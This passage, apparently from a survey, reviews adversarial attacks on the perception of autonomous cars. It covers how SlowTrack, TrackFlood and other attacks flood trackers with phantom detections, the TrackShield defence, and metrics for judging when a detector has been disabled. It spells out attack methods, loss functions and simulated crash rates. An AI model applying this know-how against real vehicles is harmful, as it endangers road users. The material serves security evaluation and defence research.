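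Jia and colleagues also found a way to disturb an established track quickly. Their attack erases a car's box and adds a false one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it with the car's track. This gives the track a false sideways speed. When the attack stops, the real box is too far from the track's predicted position to match, so the tracker has to create a new track for the car, which takes $H$ frames, while the old one survives for up to $R$ frames. On 20 driving clips, three attacked frames were enough nearly every time. Erasing the box without adding a false one succeeded at most about 25 per cent of the time unless the attack lasted for $R$ frames.

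These results assume that the attacker can place false boxes precisely. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ControlLoc* that the original evaluation specified the boxes by hand instead of making a detector produce them. When they reproduced the patch method, it succeeded in 20.69 per cent of digital tests and in none of the physical ones. Their own attack, which displays the pattern on a monitor at the back of a car, succeeded in 79 per cent of tests with a real vehicle.

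Both of these attacks target one chosen object, whereas *F&F Attack* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) disturbs most of the tracks in view at once. It erases each real box and surrounds its position with, for example, four smaller false ones. The tracker assigns one of these to the object's existing track and starts new tracks for the other three. In the next clean frame, it can match the one real detection to any of the four tracks, and if it picks a new one, the object's identity changes. Zhou and colleagues attacked three frames at a time in their tests on ByteTrack, a widely used tracker. This wouldn't incapacitate the model under the working criterion, because the objects are still on the list, but it would corrupt the motion history that the planner uses for its forecasts. *BankTweak* (2025) reports that earlier attacks that shift boxes are easy to counter by adjusting the distance settings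 used for matching.

### How phantoms accumulate

An attacker can also exploit the memory by filling it. Suppose $D$ phantoms appear in every frame, always in places where they match no existing track, and set the confirmation rule aside for a moment. The tracker holds $D$ tracks after the first frame, $2D$ after the second, and so on until the oldest expire. The total levels off at about

$$M \approx R\,D, \qquad \text{with about } R\,D^2 \text{ comparisons per frame.}$$

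Capping the number of boxes the detector outputs per frame limits $D$, but tracks can still accumulate across frames. With the cap of 10 boxes used in the EVADE tests and $R = 30$, the tracker could still accumulate 300 tracks and make 3,000 comparisons per frame, compared with 100 for ten real cars. With the usual cap of 300 boxes, it could accumulate up to 9,000 tracks and make 2.7 million comparisons per frame.

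The confirmation rule blocks the simplest version of this attack, since a phantom that appears only once never gets a confirmed track. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gets around the rule by scheduling where phantoms appear. The attack divides the image into regions and fills one region with phantoms for $H$ consecutive frames, which confirms their tracks. It then moves on to the next region, returning to each earlier one for a single frame before its tracks expire. Because trackers match boxes largely by position, phantoms in one region don't match the tracks of another.

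Each established region takes up one frame in every $R$, and a new region needs $H$ frames in a row. The schedule therefore has room for $R - H + 1$ regions, or 55 at the recommended settings.

For each frame, the attack looks for an altered image $x^*$ close to the original $x$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{score}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{area}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{match}} + \mu\,\lVert x^* - x \rVert_2.$$

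The first term (score) raises the confidence of candidates in the chosen region above the threshold, and the second (area) shrinks their boxes so that more survive NMS. The third (matching) reduces the distance between the new boxes and the lost tracks they are meant to revive. The last keeps the change to the image small. In a test with SORT, a simple Kalman-filter tracker, the attack had no effect without the score term. Removing the area term reduced the added delay by a third, and removing the matching term reduced it by a quarter.

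### How much SlowTrack slows the car's perception

Ma and colleagues tested four trackers on two datasets and three graphics cards. On average, the attack increased tracking time by 453.8 times the clean time and total pipeline time by 28.4 times, so a frame took 29.4 times as long to process as it did without the attack. Three of the 24 test results, all for the tracker FairMOT on driving scenes, account for about 60 per cent of the tracking total, so the average overstates the typical slowdown. The median tracking increase is about 236 times.

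The times in milliseconds are easier to interpret. These are for the whole pipeline on an RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card, using pedestrian videos from the MOT17 dataset:

| Tracker | Phantom Sponges | Overload | SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 199 ms | 411 ms | 1,082 ms |
| FairMOT | 359 ms | 914 ms | 1,731 ms |
| ByteTrack | 188 ms | 427 ms | 621 ms |
| BoT-SORT | 2,460 ms | 3,195 ms | 4,101 ms |

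The clean time for SORT works out to about 21 milliseconds. Phantom Sponges and Overload were designed to slow NMS, but they also slow the pipeline badly here because their phantom detections reach the tracker too. SlowTrack's advantage over Overload ranges from about 1.3 times for BoT-SORT to 2.6 times for SORT.

Ma and colleagues then modelled the delays and inserted them into Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. They used two traffic scenes and ran each combination of scene, tracker and attack ten times. The car crashed in 95 per cent of runs with SlowTrack's delays, compared with 20 per cent for Phantom Sponges and 41 per cent for Overload, two earlier attacks that they average to around 30 per cent. It never crashed without an attack. These runs tested only the effect of delay, and a planner that also received hundreds of phantoms might have behaved differently.

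SlowPerception, a later attack, uses a projector to add a universal perturbation to the scene. This creates phantom objects that increase the workload of both NMS and the tracker. In their survey, Gu and colleagues report an average latency of 2.5 seconds in the physical world and collisions in 97 per cent of simulated runs. They classify the evaluation as a simulation in which the attacked output steers the car, so the collision rate does not come from tests with a projector aimed at a moving vehicle on a road.

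### The same attack on an embedded computer

In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) ran SlowTrack's published code against ByteTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer. The average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. The detector could report at most 500 boxes per frame, so most of these tracks must have come from earlier frames.

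The tracking stage took about 43 times as long, but the whole pipeline took only about 4.5 times as long, because tracking accounted for roughly 8 per cent of the 39 milliseconds the pipeline took to process a clean frame.

The attack also ruined the tracker's output. Researchers often score it with multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{misses} + \text{false positives} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{real objects}}$$

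The real objects are summed over all frames, so one pedestrian in 400 frames counts 400 times. A perfect tracker scores 100 per cent, and the score has no lower limit because false positives can outnumber real objects. In this test, MOTA fell from 57.57 to −1,544.08 per cent. The tracker missed 8,263 of 12,075 real objects, compared with 3,860 on clean images, and reported 189,508 false ones. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that the same attack lowered the score from 57.19 to 1.08. The 1.08 cannot be MOTA for this run, since the published counts produce −1,544.

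The conditions favoured the attacker. The code ran 220 optimisation steps on each pair of frames, with no limit on how much it could change the image. It also left out the area and matching terms, so raising confidence scores alone was enough to fill the tracker. Even so, the attack failed on one of the seven video sequences, where the number of tracks grew only from 41.5 to 50.2. On the other six, it grew 82- to 201-fold.

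### Attacking a tracker behind a detector without NMS

TrackFlood targets YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, whose running time does not depend on how many objects they report. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the detector's running time stayed within 1 per cent of normal under attack, and all the added delay came from the tracker.

The attack maximises $L_{\text{flood}} + \lambda L_{\text{spread}}$, where

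$$L_{\text{flood}} = \sum_i w_i, \qquad L_{\text{spread}} = \mathrm{Var}_w(b_x) + \mathrm{Var}_w(b_y).$$

Here $w_i$ is the smooth score described earlier, so the flood term approximates the number of detections. The spread term is the variance of the box centres $(b_x, b_y)$, weighted by $w_i$, which rewards phantoms that lie far apart. Four boxes at 48, 50, 51 and 52 per cent of the image width might become one track, while boxes at 10, 40, 60 and 90 per cent would start four tracks.

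The spread term probably contributes little. The coordinates run from 0 to 1, so each variance is at most 0.25, and with the weight $\lambda = 0.1$ the term adds at most 0.05, while one extra detection adds about 1. The spread term could still guide the optimisation where the flood term is nearly flat, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test its effect separately.

RT-DETR resisted the plain count, so the flood term was replaced with one that pushes each of the detector's 300 candidates towards a score of 0.55. A universal perturbation was then trained for each detector and budget, and applied to 593 unseen street scenes from KITTI. The table shows how many times longer a frame took, with the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline in brackets. OC-SORT is a second tracker that spends most of its time on matching.

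| Detector and tracker | Budget of 8/255 | Budget of 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, ByteTrack | 1.47 (0%) | 6.90 (62%) |
| YOLOv10, OC-SORT | 2.11 (0%) | 13.54 (100%) |
| YOLO26, ByteTrack | 1.18 (0%) | 3.10 (0%) |
| YOLO26, OC-SORT | 1.37 (0%) | 5.09 (72%) |
| RT-DETR, ByteTrack | 1.09 (0%) | 1.90 (26%) |
| RT-DETR, OC-SORT | 1.11 (0%) | 2.19 (78%) |

At the usual budget of 8/255, the attack causes a measurable delay but no missed deadlines with either tracker. Only the larger budget, which Gu and colleagues treat as a stress test, causes serious failures. At that budget, OC-SORT misses every deadline when paired with YOLOv10, but not with the other two detectors. YOLOv10 output 238 objects per frame and YOLO26 only 98, which largely explains the difference between them. RT-DETR misses more deadlines than YOLO26 despite a much smaller slowdown, because its larger network leaves less time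 before the deadline.

The relative slowdown can mislead, as it does with BoT-SORT. This tracker first estimates how the camera has moved, which took about 12 to 21 milliseconds per frame regardless of the number of detections. In a paired test on four clips, the flood made tracking 3.08 times slower with this step switched off but only 1.23 times slower with it on, because the step makes the normal time longer without removing the extra work. BoT-SORT behind RT-DETR missed 70 per cent of deadlines even at 4/255, where the attack had almost no effect.

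The slowdown also varies between runs, from 1.05-fold to 1.22-fold across four sets of measurements for RT-DETR with ByteTrack at 8/255. Many of the phantoms were chairs, umbrellas and other objects that a driving system could discard by class before tracking. Gu and colleagues didn't test an attack limited to road-user classes.

### Capping the tracker's workload

The simplest defence is to limit how many detections the detector passes to the tracker. Gu and colleagues tested a cap that passes on only the $K$ detections with the highest scores. For RT-DETR, a cap of 10 reduced the slowdown from 8 to 1 per cent but kept only 42 per cent of the detections on clean images. This was not worth the lost detections, because the 8 per cent slowdown had not caused any missed deadlines. For YOLO26, which outputs fewer detections, the same cap kept 95 per cent of clean detections and reduced the slowdown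 from 17 to 10 per cent.

Even with such a cap, phantoms can accumulate to roughly $K \times R$ tracks. TrackShield therefore works inside the tracker and combines three controls:

- **A matching cap** limits the tracks and detections that enter each matching stage. It is always on.
- **A creation cap** allows at most 15 new tracks per frame when the tracker's workload looks abnormal.
- **Pruning** deletes suspicious tracks when the abnormal workload persists, normally after three suspicious frames out of five.

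ByteTrack matches tracks to detections in three stages, first using high-scoring detections, then low-scoring ones, and finally matching provisional tracks. Gu and colleagues cap these stages at 24 tracks by 20 detections, 4 by 19, and 2 by 4, just above the 99th percentile of clean traffic. The tracker then makes at most 480 + 76 + 8 = 564 comparisons per frame, even under attack.

| Condition on the Orin | Average tracks | Tracking time | Frames over 50 ms |
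|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, creation cap and pruning only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, matching caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, all three | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

Gu and colleagues used a 50-millisecond deadline here because the pipeline already took more than 33 milliseconds on clean images. Against that deadline, the full defence restores timing almost completely. On clean video, it adds about 1 millisecond per frame and lowers MOTA by about one point. But a more sensitive alarm setting pruned real objects, which reduced MOTA on clean video from 57.57 to 17.43.

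In a separate accuracy test on the attacked video, the defended tracker missed 12,047 of the 12,075 real objects, compared with 8,263 without the defence. The defence also removed nearly all of the false positives, leaving 36. The planner would receive its object list on time, but the list would be almost empty, so the effect of the attack would change from flooding to suppression. The model is still incapacitated under the working criterion.

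The pruning rule partly explains why the tracker misses real objects. It deletes any track with at least two of three features: low age, few recent matches and low confidence. Every new track has the first two, so during a sustained alarm the tracker deletes each new track as soon as it appears, whether the object is real or false. When Gu and colleagues relaxed the rule, the tracker still missed over 95 per cent of real objects. The matching caps favour high-scoring detections and the attack maximises the scores of its phantoms, so the phantoms probably displaced the real objects that the detector still found.

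Gu and colleagues argue that a timely but degraded output gives monitoring and fallback systems a chance to respond, while a stalled pipeline leaves the car acting on old information. Those systems can respond only if they can distinguish the degraded output from an empty road. TrackShield's alarm could help, since at the default setting it was active on 94.8 per cent of attacked frames in the accuracy test.

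The guarantee also covers only matching. One version of BoT-SORT runs a second neural network on every detection to compare objects by appearance. Under attack, its tracking stage took 26.65 seconds per frame, and TrackShield reduced this only to 10.94 seconds. The appearance network accounted for about 10.85 seconds of the reduced time, because it processes the detections before the matching caps apply. An admission cap in front of the tracker would also limit the appearance network's work, so Gu and colleagues regard the two defences as complementary.

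## Which accuracy measures show that a detector has been disabled?

Under attack, TrackShield's object list contained hardly any objects, real or false. Someone who checked only for false positives would have thought TrackShield excellent. Other measures have similar gaps, including mean average precision (mAP), which most attack studies report.

### What average precision measures

Precision and recall describe a detector at one confidence threshold, while average precision (AP) covers all thresholds at once. To compute it for one object class, the scoring software ranks every reported box by confidence and works down the list. Whenever recall rises, it multiplies the rise by the precision at that point, then adds up the results. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, write this as

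$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $R_n$ and $P_n$ are recall and precision at the $n$-th threshold. Suppose four cars are in view and a detector reports four boxes, scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The third box is false and the fourth car has no box. The first two boxes each raise recall by 0.25 at a precision of 1, and the last raises it by 0.25 at a precision of 3/4. AP is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.69.

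mAP is a plain mean over classes, so if a detector scores equally well on ten classes and an attack hides every pedestrian, mAP falls by only a tenth. mAP also depends on how much a predicted box must overlap the true box to count as a match, measured by intersection over union (IoU). The common variant mAP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. Another variant, mAP50–95, averages the results for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it also falls when the detector still finds every object but places the boxes slightly wrong.

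### The same flood at two confidence levels

Suppose an image contains four real objects of one class, and a detector has a confidence threshold of 0.25 and no limit on reported boxes. It reports the four objects at 0.9 confidence, and an attack adds 296 phantoms at 0.3. The planner receives 300 boxes, of which 1.3 per cent are real. AP is still 100 per cent, because all four real objects rank above the phantoms, and detections ranked after recall reaches 1 don't affect AP.

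If the attack raises the phantoms' confidence scores to 0.95, the planner receives the same 300 boxes, but all the phantoms now rank above the real objects. Recall stays at 0 until the threshold falls to 0.9, where recall jumps to 1 and precision is 4/300.

| Measure | Phantoms at 0.3 | Phantoms at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| False positives per image | 296 | 296 |
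| AP | 100% | 1.3% |

AP depends only on the order of the scores. It would make the same jump if the phantoms moved from 0.89 to 0.91. (Some benchmarks exaggerate the jump. Ceccarelli and Montecchi follow one that ignores every point with precision or recall below 0.1, so the second case would score 0.)

Real floods rarely just add low-scoring phantoms. Phantom Sponges mostly does this, but it also greatly reduced mAP in the Underload tests, presumably because it hides real objects too. A large fall in mAP is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but a small fall doesn't rule out a flood.

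AP can also fail to reveal suppression. If an attack divides every score by ten, the scores of the four real objects drop to 0.09, and the detector reports nothing at a threshold of 0.25. But AP stays at 100 per cent, because benchmark software usually counts boxes with scores as low as about 0.001 and the attack hasn't changed their order.

*Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) measured how far mAP and the number of detections can diverge. It counted detections at a confidence threshold of 0.25, computed mAP from a threshold of 0.001 upwards, and subtracted the percentage of detections lost from the percentage of mAP lost. The table shows three results for the same kind of attack, which tries to lower every confidence score. EMS-YOLO is a spiking network, whose units exchange on-off pulses to save energy on special chips, and YOLOv3-tiny is a conventional network.

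| Detector and budget | Detections lost | mAP lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMS-YOLO, 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% | −16.3 |
| EMS-YOLO, 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% | +63.0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 8/255 | 99.6% | 95.9% | −3.7 |

In the first row, mAP understates the suppression, probably because some correct boxes fell below 0.25 but still counted towards mAP. In the second, the detector still produced 71 per cent as many boxes as before, but nearly all of them were wrong. This second pattern may be uncommon, since it appeared in only one of the four spiking detectors, and a stronger version of the attack removed 89 per cent of both the boxes and the mAP.

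### Counting misses and false alarms separately

The simplest remedy is to report precision and recall at the threshold the car uses. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both alongside mAP50 for a YOLOv8 model trained to find stop signs. Under random noise, precision was 95.9 per cent and recall was 63.1 per cent, so the detector missed more than a third of the signs but raised few false alarms. Under a one-step gradient attack, precision was 89.7 per cent and recall was 61.0 per cent. Both figures are worse than under noise, but mAP50 was higher, at 72.7 per cent compared with 70.5, so a reader who saw only mAP50 would conclude that the noise was more harmful.

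The number of false positives per image measures the size of a flood of false detections. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of radar images, reports this number together with the share of real objects missed, because missed targets, false alarms and misplaced boxes can all lower mAP. Its attack made the detector miss 41.3 per cent of targets and produced 1.02 false positives per image. A driving study would also need to report where the false boxes appear, since 296 boxes in the sky may not affect the planner. The average also hides bursts, because one false box in each of 100 images gives the same result as 100 false boxes in one image and none in the other 99.

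Studies of latency attacks often report the share of original detections that survive, as Shapira and colleagues did for Phantom Sponges. This measure needs no hand-drawn labels, but it treats the detector's output on the clean image as correct, including any mistakes. Suppose a detector finds six of ten real objects on the clean image and also reports one that isn't there. Under attack it detects only three of the six real objects. It has kept three of its seven original detections, or 43 per cent, but its recall is only 30 per cent.

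### One frame, three success rates

"Attack success rate" sounds more definite than mAP, but researchers use it for quite different things. Cao and colleagues give the usual definition for object detectors,

$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{true positives under attack}}{\text{real objects}},$$

which is one minus recall. Their own alternative counts an image as a success if at least one person has no box touching them. *DETOUR* (2026), a study of backdoors planted during training, uses a separate definition for each goal. For "global disappearance", the attack succeeds on an image only if the detector misses every object in it. For false objects, a single phantom of the chosen class is enough.

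In a frame with ten pedestrians, an attack might remove one completely, shrink the boxes of three others until they no longer match, and leave six alone. The usual definition gives 40 per cent. Cao and colleagues' definition counts the frame as a success, which gives 100 per cent, and the global definition gives 0.

The choice of measure can change which attack looks stronger. Cao and colleagues compared their patch with the older T-SEA patch, training and testing both on the small version of YOLOv3. Their patch reduced mAP to 3.2 per cent, compared with 10.8 per cent for T-SEA, and had a higher object-level success rate (92.1 per cent compared with 85.3 per cent). But T-SEA hid at least one person completely in 80.1 per cent of images, compared with 75.3 per cent for the new patch.

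Global disappearance is the closest of these definitions to suppression, but it is too strict. A detector that reports one object out of ten has a recall of 0.1 and is useless for driving, yet under this definition the attack has failed. *CIS-BA* (2025), another backdoor study, measures the share of video frames in which the detector misses a particular person. This measure is useful for an attack on one pedestrian, but it doesn't show whether the detector still reports other objects.

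*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) shows that how accurately a defence locates the patch is a poor guide to how well it protects the detector. The paper therefore uses AP and attack success rate as its core measures instead.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the planner

All the measures described so far give a missed car the same weight, whether it is parked behind a fence or braking directly ahead. Researchers have tried several ways of weighting errors by danger, one of which uses a planner.

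Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to forecast where a car will drive, given a map and the objects around it. They run it once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the objects that detector $A$ finds in the sensor data $s$. Their measure, planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the difference between the two forecasts over the next few seconds:

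$$\mathrm{PKL}(A) = \sum_{0<\Delta\le T} D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*_{\le t})\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(s_{\le t}))\big)$$

Here $p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta})$ is the forecast probability of each position after a delay $\Delta$. The divergence $D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum P \log(P/Q)$ is zero when the forecasts agree. As a simplified example, suppose the car can only stop or continue, and the planner gives stopping a probability of 90 per cent when it is given the true objects. If the detector misses a parked car and this probability falls to 88 per cent, the divergence is 0.002, whereas missing a pedestrian ahead and falling to 10 per cent would give a divergence of 1.76.

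Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from recorded scenes. PKL rose more when the missing vehicles were close or fast, while the standard score of the nuScenes driving dataset hardly changed. They also showed people 75 scenes in which the two measures ranked the danger of two sets of errors differently. Of 730 answers, 79 per cent matched PKL's ranking, although some comments suggest that not everyone understood the task.

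PKL is difficult to use as a measure of incapacitation because it depends on what the car was about to do. One of the best-scoring scenes for a leading detector contained several false pedestrians, which made no difference because the car was waiting at a traffic light. An attack that ruined the object list in such a scene might barely change the PKL score and still leave the car unable to pull away safely.

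PKL also depends on the planner, and Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, point out that different planners or training methods could give inconsistent results. Still, PKL captures information that AP does not. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, applied it to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge and found it only somewhat correlated with mAP. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, compared two detectors and found that the one with an AP of 0.32 had a median PKL of 0.99, far better than the 22.7 of the one with an AP of 0.45.

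They warn, however, that PKL measures distance from a reference path, not safety. In one scene, a detector scored a bus below its threshold, so the bus was dropped from the detections. Keeping every nearby object regardless of score restored the bus and produced a visibly safer path. But over all ten test sequences, the same rule let in many false detections and made the mean PKL slightly worse (81.4 instead of 79.0).

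### Weighting errors by distance and collision course

Deng and colleagues avoid the planner by measuring geometry. Their support distance is the shortest distance from the boundary $B(o)$ of an object to a line through the car. The lateral line runs along the car's heading, and the longitudinal line runs across it. For either line $l_\alpha$,

$$SD_\alpha = \min_{p \in B(o)} d(p, l_\alpha), \qquad SDE_\alpha = SD_\alpha^{\text{true}} - SD_\alpha^{\text{predicted}},$$

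and the support distance error (SDE) is the larger of the two absolute errors. If a lorry's side is really 1.2 metres from the line of travel and the detector puts it at 0.8, the lateral error is 0.4 metres. The sign is positive because the predicted box sticks out too far towards the path.

IoU barely reflects such errors. The boxes had a mean IoU of 0.903 when a predicted collision was real, and 0.904 when the detector missed a collision or predicted a false one. The mean SDE was 0.11 metres in the first group and 0.16 metres in the second.

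SDE compares a predicted box with the real object, so it is undefined for objects the detector misses. Deng and colleagues therefore build it into AP. A box counts as correct if its SDE is below 20 centimetres, and each object or false box is weighted by $1/d^3$, where $d$ is its distance from the car. A phantom 5 metres away then counts as much as a thousand phantoms at 50 metres. The resulting measure, SDE-APD, is still an area under a precision-recall curve, so low-scoring phantoms don't lower it, just as they don't lower ordinary AP.

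Ceccarelli and Montecchi's 2022 measures also take movement into account. They give each object three scores between 0 and 1, based on its distance $d$, the closest distance $r$ at which it will pass if nothing changes speed or direction, and the time $\Delta t$ until it does so. The distance score is

$$\kappa_d = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{D_{\max}^2}\right),$$

and the other two have the same form, with limits $R_{\max}$ and $T_{\max}$. The combined weight is

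$$\kappa = 1 - (1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t).$$

With limits of 20 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a pedestrian 12 metres away who will pass at 10 metres in 4 seconds has scores of 0.64, 0.75 and 0.75, and a weight of 0.98. A car 18 metres away and leaving has only its distance score, 0.19. These weights replace the plain counts in recall and precision:

$$R_S = \frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa'}{\sum_{TP}\kappa + \sum_{FN}\kappa}, \qquad P_R = \frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa}{\sum_{TP}\kappa' + \sum_{FP}\kappa'}$$

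The sums run over true positives, false negatives and false positives. The weight $\kappa$ comes from an object's true position and speed, and $\kappa'$ from the detector's estimates. If a detector finds nine departing cars and misses the pedestrian, its ordinary recall is 0.90, but its safety-weighted recall $R_S$ is 1.71/2.69 = 0.64. (This assumes accurate estimates. An attack that makes found objects look closer than they are would raise $R_S$, though the formula caps it at 1.)

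The weighted version of AP changed the ranking of nine detectors in 567 of 1,500 combinations of limits under the strictest matching rule, and in 1,425 under the loosest. Many of the differences in score are small. In one example, the detector with the highest AP lost first place on the weighted measure by 0.926 to 0.929.

### Newer danger-weighted measures

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts measures of danger by whether they use time, distance or the set of places a road user could reach. The best-known measure, time to collision, applies only to objects on a collision course and requires a chosen threshold below which an object counts as critical.

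Two further measures account for how severe a collision would be. *EPSM* (2025) combines the danger posed by a missed object with the likely severity of hitting it. In an example from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), a detector reports five of nine objects and no false ones, so its precision is 100 per cent and its recall 56 per cent. Its safety score is 0 because one of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could hit. That score may be reasonable as a measure of safety, but a detector that misses all nine objects also scores 0, so the measure can't distinguish one fatal error from a complete loss of service.

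Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors as braking. For a phantom at range $R$, which the car approaches at a closing speed $\Delta v$ with a reaction time $t_r$, the braking needed in frame $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t_r)}.$$

False Speed Reduction is the average of $a_i$ multiplied by the phantom's duration. A phantom that required gentle braking (1.46 m/s²) for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while one that required hard braking (6.4 m/s²) for 1.5 seconds scored 9.5 m/s. For missed objects, the Maximum Deceleration Rate is the hardest braking that would have been needed at any moment during the miss.

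Neither measure predicts what a car would do. The highest False Speed Reduction in Kaul and colleagues' results is 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, which is physically impossible for a car. The recorded car never slows down in response, so the formula counts the same braking again in every frame. The filter for possible collisions is also loose, and about 90 per cent of the missed cars with critical scores on nuScenes were outside the recorded car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to find errors worth examining, not to certify safety.

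The studies behind PKL, SDE, the criticality weights and the braking measures all tested ordinary detector errors or random noise, not attacks, so the value of these measures for denial of service is inferred from their formulas. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2021) provides some indirect support. It found that ghost objects at the roadside greatly reduced precision but had little influence on driving.

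The table compares the measures across the three routes to incapacitation. "Displaced" means that a limit on the number of reported boxes has pushed real objects off the list.

| Measure | Suppression | False-positive flood | Late output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in mAP | Usually, but not if scores fall and keep their order | Only if phantoms outscore real objects or displace them | No |
| Recall at the car's threshold | Yes | Only if real objects are displaced | No |
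| Share of original detections kept | Yes, for objects found on the clean image | Only if real objects are displaced | No |
| False positives per image | No | Yes | No |
| Success rate: share of objects missed | Yes | Only if real objects are displaced | No |
| Success rate: every object missed | Only if it is total | Only if all real objects are displaced | No |
| Success rate: at least one false object | No | Yes, but one phantom gives the same result | No |
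| PKL | If the planned path changes | If the planned path changes | No |
| SDE-APD | Usually, mainly for near objects | Only if phantoms outscore real objects or displace them | No |
| Safety-weighted recall | Yes | Only if real objects are displaced | No |
| Reliability-weighted precision | No | Yes, mainly for dangerous positions | No |
| False Speed Reduction | No | Yes, if phantoms last and lie ahead | No |
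| Maximum Deceleration Rate | Yes, if braking would be needed | Only if real objects are displaced | No |

The last column is the same for every measure because each one compares an output with the frame it came from, no matter how long the computer took to produce it. Recall and false positives, both measured at the car's own threshold, are the best basic pair for the other two routes. Restricting both to relevant objects and the planned path gives the first two conditions of the working criterion.

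### Choosing the threshold and the clean baseline

Published confidence thresholds vary widely. Saha and colleagues evaluated their patches at 0.005, Kang and Baek counted detections at 0.25, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) chose 0.55 for one detector because it gave the lowest PKL. Using the same threshold for every model doesn't make a comparison fair. Kaul and colleagues applied 0.1 to three detectors and acknowledge that this gave each a different balance of precision and recall, since a score of 0.1 means something different in each.

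A study should use the vehicle's real threshold if it is known. Otherwise, a sensible choice is the threshold that gives the most usable frames on clean footage from similar roads. The tester should then keep that threshold for the attacked footage. Raising it to 0.5 afterwards would remove all 296 phantoms in the first half of the example above, but nothing would trigger that change in a car that hasn't detected the attack. Testing a few neighbouring thresholds would show how much the results depend on the choice.

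Cao and colleagues treat the detector's output on the clean image as ground truth, so the baseline score is 100 per cent by definition. This isolates the effect of the attack but doesn't show whether the detector was good enough to begin with. To check that, a study of incapacitation needs hand-drawn labels, at least for the relevant objects.

Patch studies also need a harmless patch as a control. Pavlitskaya and colleagues and Saha and colleagues used white ones. Even with a control, small differences may not be meaningful. Kang and Baek's clean mAP varied by up to 0.03 between runs of the same test, so they compared each attacked result with the clean result from the same run.

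### How long the misses last

Recall does not show how long each failure lasts. Suppose a detector misses every object in 20 of 100 frames and finds every object in the rest. If every frame contains the same number of objects, recall is 80 per cent whether the failures fall on every fifth frame or come 20 in a row. At 10 frames per second and 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the car covers 2.5 metres per frame. When the failures are spread out, it travels 2.5 metres at a time without a detection, and the tracker can probably bridge each gap. When they are consecutive, it travels 50 metres without a detection.

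The longest run of misses separates the two. Let $u_t$ be 1 if frame $t$ is unusable and 0 otherwise. Then

$$L = \max\{\,b-a+1 : u_a = u_{a+1} = \dots = u_b = 1\,\}.$$

At $f$ frames per second, a blackout of $L$ frames lasts $L/f$ seconds, and a vehicle moving at speed $v$ travels $vL/f$ metres in that time. A blackout meets the working criterion when $L$ reaches $n$. If $u_t$ also marks late frames as unusable, $L$ covers all three routes to incapacitation.

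A second version should track each object separately. A detector that misses one of ten pedestrians in every frame has a recall of 0.9, whether it misses a different person each time or the same person for ten seconds. Of the danger-weighted measures above, only False Speed Reduction grows with duration, and it applies to phantoms. The Maximum Deceleration Rate uses only the worst moment, so a half-second miss can score the same as a 16-second one.

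Long recordings produce longer runs by chance. If each frame fails independently with probability $p$, the longest run in $N$ frames is typically about

$$\log_{1/p}\big(N(1-p)\big).$$

For $p = 0.2$, the longest run expected by chance is between two and three frames in a clip of 100, and between five and six in a recording of 10,000. A run of 20 in 100 frames is therefore very unlikely to occur by chance. The clean and attacked clips must be equally long for a fair comparison. If a clip ends during a blackout, the measured length of the blackout is only a minimum.

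Time to recovery measures what happens once the attack stops. Let $e$ be the last attacked frame and $g$ the first of $m$ usable frames in a row. Recovery takes

$$T_{\text{rec}} = \frac{g-e-1}{f}$$

seconds. Requiring several good frames prevents a single lucky one from counting as a recovery, and the number of frames the tracker needs to confirm an object is a natural choice for $m$. Suppose an attack covers frames 41 to 60 at 10 frames per second, and frames 43 to 66 are unusable. The longest run is 24 frames, or 60 metres at 25 metres per second. Recovery takes 0.6 seconds, so the car drives the last 15 of those metres after the attack has ended.

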